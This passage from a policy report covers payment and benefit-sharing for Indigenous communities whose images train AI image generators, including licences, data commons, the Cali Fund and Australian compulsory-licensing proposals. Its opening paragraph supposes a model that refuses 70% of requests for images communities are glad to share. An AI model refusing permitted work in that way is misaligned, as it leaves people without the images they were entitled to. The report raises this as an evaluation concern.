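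The score also counts every failure equally. Eighteen badly drawn costumes and eighteen recognisable secret objects both give a failure rate of 3%, and only the community can judge whether either is tolerable. The community would also need to see the results of the refusal test. Another model might fail on 2 of the 600 prompts, and so look far safer by this score, but refuse 420 of 600 requests (70%) for images the community is glad to share.

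## Sharing benefits with communities

Payment is appropriate for images that a community is willing to share, but it does not make a forbidden use permissible. If a company trains an image generator on the photograph that an intruder took inside a kiva and then pays the Hopi, it has still copied something they would have refused to release.

Whether money can help depends on what the community objects to. Rangi Kipa, the moko artist who advised against putting Robley's book online, expected other people to profit from the designs. A share of the profit, along with a say over who uses the designs, would partly address that objection. A share of the profit would not help a Pueblo that objects because its uninitiated members should not learn what a picture shows.

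An offer of money can also weaken consent, because a community short of funds may find it hard to refuse. With restricted material, the developer should first ask the community whether it would allow any use, and discuss a price only if the answer is yes.

A developer that has already used a restricted image may owe compensation, much as the carpet importer in *Milpurrurru* owed the artists damages for cultural harm. A community that accepts such money has not agreed to further use, and the parties should put this in the written settlement.

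### The main options

| Option | Who receives what | Who decides | What a community can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The community gets its name on the record | Whoever writes the record | Little, unless a contract or licence requires the credit |
| Licence fee | The copyright owner, or whoever holds the files, gets money | The two parties to the licence | Payment and limits on use, but only if the community is a party |
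| Collective licence | Members of a licensing body share its income | The body, under its own rules | The body can pursue users; one member rarely sets the terms |
| Revenue fund | Communities share a percentage of companies' income | The fund's board, or governments | Nothing while companies pay voluntarily |
| Community-held data or models | The community keeps the files, the income and the skills | The community | Access itself, since it can refuse to hand over a copy |
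| Paid jobs or training | Individuals get wages or skills | Usually the employer | The employment contract |

Attribution is the least expensive benefit to provide, but dataset makers often fail to provide it. In *The Data We Don't See*, Noh (2026) summarises an audit of more than 1,800 AI training datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project at MIT. Over 70% of the datasets lacked attribution information, and more than half had wrongly categorised licences. A dataset can credit a community, but it normally isn't possible to tell whose pictures influenced a particular output of a finished image generator. Some communities won't want credit, because naming them beside a ceremonial object helps people find more.

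Licence fees work best for new photographs, because a community can commission its own photographer, acquire the copyright by contract and license the pictures on its own terms. For old photographs, the fee usually goes to a museum, a stock library or the photographer's heirs, and the community gets a share only if the recipient chooses to pass one on.

Jobs pay community members directly and can improve the dataset, as with the Indigenous research assistants who will screen recordings for the Aboriginal English project. But wages are payment for work, so a company that hires community members as annotators has not paid the community for its images. The jobs also end with the project, unless the training prepares people to run their own.

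### Te Hiku Media's licence

The best-known community licence for AI data is the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence from Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station that refused to sell its recordings. The station's co-director Peter-Lucas Jones gives the reasoning in IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*: "In the digital world, data is like land". Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from, without claiming to own it. Outsiders need its permission, and benefits are supposed to return to Māori.

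Te Hiku also built its own speech recogniser for the Māori language. IC Magazine reports that the model, released in 2021, was 92% accurate and outperformed those of international technology companies. Te Hiku combined archive recordings with new ones by fluent speakers, and the magazine credits the result to decades of language revival rather than corporate money or huge computers. A licence is worth more to a community that can use the data itself, because the community can turn down a bad offer and still benefit from the data.

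Much of this would work for images the community holds. A community with its own photographic archive could require permission for each use, forbid using the images to train image generators, and demand a share of any income. It could also train a small model to search the archive or suggest captions in its own language.

However, speech differs from photographs in ways that limit the comparison. The fluent speakers who made new recordings knew they were contributing to a Māori project, whereas outsiders took many of the restricted photographs. A licence binds anyone who accepts it or needs it to copy a work lawfully. A company that takes an out-of-copyright photograph from a museum's page does not need the community's licence and may never see it.

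A speech recogniser outputs text, so its users do not normally hear the recordings it was trained on, but an image generator may reproduce a picture it has memorised. A community that wants to follow Te Hiku's example with sensitive images would therefore do better to start with a classifier or a search tool and keep it on its own machines.

### Data commons

A community that lacks Te Hiku's resources may need help to reach the same position. In 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre on governance, set up a programme to support Indigenous "data commons". *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, a press release in The Living Library, defines these as shared arrangements that let communities decide together how others manage, access and use their data, and that return the benefits to them.

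AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) describes the most recent step, a meeting the three organisations held in New York on 22 September with Indigenous leaders, technologists, charities, researchers and companies. UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October. The participants called for Indigenous peoples to have decision-making power from the earliest stages of designing a system, not just to have their languages included in it.

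The programme will take five or six Indigenous-led teams through six months of online training and mentoring. According to The Living Library, the teams also get help writing funding proposals, which they present to possible funders at the end. They still have to find the money to run a commons.

The programme does not bind any company. AIthropology Lab points out that Microsoft is taking part in a discussion about the terms on which others may use the communities' data, and that communities and companies have very unequal funds, skills and bargaining power. The training still has value, but a team should get separate legal advice before negotiating with any of the sponsors.

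Several communities could pool the pictures they have chosen to share on a server they control, as the OCAP principles envisage for First Nations data. Each community would accept or refuse requests for its own pictures. Developers would pay a fee, which the communities would divide by a rule agreed in advance. The combined collection would give the communities more bargaining power than any of them would have alone.

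Common rules also have a drawback. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, reports on a GovLab webinar with three Indigenous experts. One of its main themes was that a single model of governance becomes a means of top-down pressure. Developers will want one standard contract, so the communities should decide which terms they can have in common, such as the fee and the method of payment, and leave the decision about each kind of image to its source community.

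Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that belongs to the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, already helps communities publish cultural and language datasets on their own terms, as an alternative to having companies scrape the material without explicit consent. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) mentions the platform in a report on a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, that wants better data for neglected languages. This suggests that the largest developers need material that only communities can supply, though it is not evidence of similar demand for photographs.

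### The Cali Fund

Data commons and licences depend on agreements about particular collections. The Cali Fund, which members of the UN's biodiversity treaty created in 2024, does not need such agreements because it charges companies according to their size. It covers digital sequence information, the data scientists get by reading the genes of plants, animals and microbes. Public databases offer this data free, and companies use it to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. As with scraped photographs, a company may use millions of records without knowing which ones mattered.

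The formula in decision 16/2 of the Convention on Biological Diversity applies to companies in sectors that benefit from the data if they exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Such a company should pay 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue each year. A company whose profit is less than 10% of its revenue pays less under the profit option, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

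Kalpavriksh (2025), an Indian environmental group, explains that public databases and public research institutions are not expected to pay. If governments copied this rule for images, a non-profit dataset maker such as LAION might be exempt, while a company selling an image generator trained on LAION's dataset would have to pay.

Half of the fund is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, and the other half for developing countries and those with economies in transition. The fund's designers said it might raise a billion dollars a year. It began operating in February 2025, and by 20 October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from Prozomix ($5,000), E-BIOM ($1,085) and TierraViva AI ($1,000). Two other companies had pledged a total of $3,571.

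The main reason is that companies do not have to pay. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Another expert said that no country had a law encouraging contributions. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and whether a certificate of payment would protect them from having to pay again under national law.

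The drug industry also objects to the design. Its international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026) report in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* that the federation lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the scheme. An AI company could raise the same objections to a fund for images, arguing that copyright law already covers the matter or that Indigenous pictures contribute almost nothing to its product.

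Governments had a chance to tighten the scheme at a summit in Yerevan in October 2026, where the Convention on Biological Diversity had scheduled a decision on the final thresholds and rates. The summit president's draft, published by the Convention as *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, instead proposed to reaffirm the existing rates and study alternatives. The draft also asked for views on what "direct and indirect use" of the data means, although companies' liability depends on that phrase. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the summit's major texts, and describes the fund as "nearly empty". The next summit is in 2028.

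The same draft shows that dividing a fund is hard even before the money arrives. It would allow payments before 2028 only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Of the half for Indigenous peoples and local communities, 90% would go to those in developing countries and countries with economies in transition, and 10% to those in developed countries. Each country's share of the 90% would depend mostly on an index of its biodiversity. This division may be reasonable for genes, but if a fund for images copied it, Māori, Hopi, Aboriginal Australian and all other communities in rich countries would share 5% of the total.

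The draft would also let communities receive money directly, through institutions they choose, as well as through national governments. A fund for images should pay communities directly, because a people whose government does not recognise them could otherwise get nothing.

### Australia's committee and compulsory licences

A government could make payment compulsory. Australia's parliament moved towards this on 24 November 2026, when its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee made more than 40 recommendations and argued that companies should pay creators and rights holders whose work trains their models.

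In Recommendation 31, which Bansal quotes, the committee asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for these people to get paid, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. It also recommended openness about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. The committee did not specify how payment would work, and none of this is law. The government is still consulting and expects to have draft legislation in early 2027.

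The recommendation refers to companies that train large language models in Australia. Read literally, it leaves out developers that train abroad, and perhaps companies that make only image generators. It also concerns creators and rights holders, and a source community is often neither. Dynamic Business does not mention Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) in its summary of the recommendations. Because ICIP is not yet a legal right in Australia, a scheme based on copyright would pay a living Aboriginal painter but not the people shown in Mountford's 1940 photographs.

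The government has been considering three ways to arrange licences, according to the Digital Creators Coalition's letter of 2 November to the prime minister:

- Under a statutory licence, the law gives developers permission and entitles owners to payment.
- Under extended collective licensing, a body that represents many owners can also license the work of owners who have not joined it, usually unless they opt out.
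- The third option is licensing quotas, for which the government has published no legislative text.

The Digital Creators Coalition, which represents film, music, publishing and other creative industries, objects that a statutory licence would reduce copyright to a claim on a fund. At present, owners can negotiate and refuse bad terms. Much of the coalition's letter concerns the price its members could get, but its point about refusal applies even more strongly to communities. A record company with the power to refuse would still sell most of its songs for enough money. The Ganalbingu owners of Bulun Bulun's waterhole design might have refused mass production at any price, and under a statutory licence they would be paid for a use that their law forbids.

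The best argument for compulsory licensing is that voluntary licensing has produced so little. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for Australian songwriters, told the committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. APRA AMCOS has an interest in the outcome, because those companies might have to pay its members, but its evidence still suggests that a small clan of artists would wait a long time for an offer. Most of the music industry, however, does not conclude that licensing should be compulsory. Cedar News reports that the industry remains opposed to any change, and in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS welcomes the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

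On 20 November, Shine Lawyers opened an investigation into a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. According to Bansal, such a lawsuit would conflict with a payment scheme because claimants would argue that training should not have happened without consent, whereas the scheme assumes that it can go ahead for a price.

If Australia adopts a compulsory licence, it could exempt culturally restricted works. A community or artist would notify the licensing body that a work is outside the scheme, without explaining why, and developers would then need the usual permission to use it. The body should keep the list of exempt works confidential and check developers' files against digital fingerprints of those works. An exemption would cover only works still in copyright, so older photographs would need a separate rule.

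### Dividing money that nobody can trace

At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1% of revenue, an AI company with $1 billion in annual revenue would pay $1 million a year into a fund for images. If half were reserved for Indigenous peoples and 100 communities shared it equally, each would receive $5,000 a year. If it were shared among the more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures in the United Nations estimate, each would receive less than $100.

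Five thousand dollars is useful to a village archive but small compared with the work developers ask for. In the earlier example of a consultation on 4,000 images, each community's time cost about $3,000. If the company counted that fee toward the $5,000, less than $2,000 would be left as a benefit, so it should pay for consultation separately.

Which revenue the rate applies to matters as much as the rate itself. The draft from Yerevan raises the possibility of applying it only to revenue from products and services that use the data. If image products brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, this would cut each community's share to $500.

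An equal split may seem crude, since some communities have far more pictures in the dataset than others. In principle, a developer could measure what each community's images contribute. It would train one model on the whole dataset D and another on D without the images of community *i*, and compare how well they perform:

contribution of *i* = V(D) − V(D without *i*),

where V is the model's score on some test. For 100 communities, this means training 101 models. It can also give absurd results. If two communities have near-identical pictures of a shared style of basket, removing either set changes almost nothing, so both appear to have contributed nothing, although removing both sets would damage the model.

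The usual correction is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a community's contribution over every order in which the communities could have joined the dataset. With 100 communities there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰, so a developer can only estimate the value from a sample. Even an exact value would measure only how useful the images were to the model, so a single photograph of a secret ceremony would score close to zero, however much its loss meant to the community.

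A fund therefore needs a rule that does not depend on tracing. The table applies four simple rules to the same $500,000, using invented figures. Together, the 100 communities have 500,000 images and a million members. Community A has 10,000 of the images and 1,000 members, while community B has 50 images and 20,000 members.

| Rule | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $5,000 | $5,000 |
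| By number of images | $10,000 | $50 |
| By number of members | $500 | $10,000 |
| Half equally, half by number of images | $7,500 | $2,525 |

Paying communities by the number of images would give the most to those that outsiders photographed most, and someone would have to identify and count the pictures. It would also reward a community for leaving restricted images in the dataset. Paying by number of members would avoid these problems, but a small community may have lost more than a large one. Equal shares are easy to administer and hard to manipulate, though the fund would have to decide what counts as one community.

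With sums this small, communities might get more from pooling part of the money. The whole $500,000 could employ about five people at $100,000 each, who might search datasets on request, maintain fingerprint lists for the communities that want them and negotiate with developers. A board appointed by the communities should decide how to spend the money, since a company that decided this would in effect be running its own charity. The board should also reserve some for peoples whose pictures nobody has identified yet. Reserving a fifth would reduce this year's equal shares from $5,000 to $4,000.

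The fund should not make payments conditional on communities leaving their images in the dataset. If a community lost its share by withdrawing its photographs, it would be under financial pressure to consent to their continued use. A community that refuses all training could still receive a share for companies' past use of its images.
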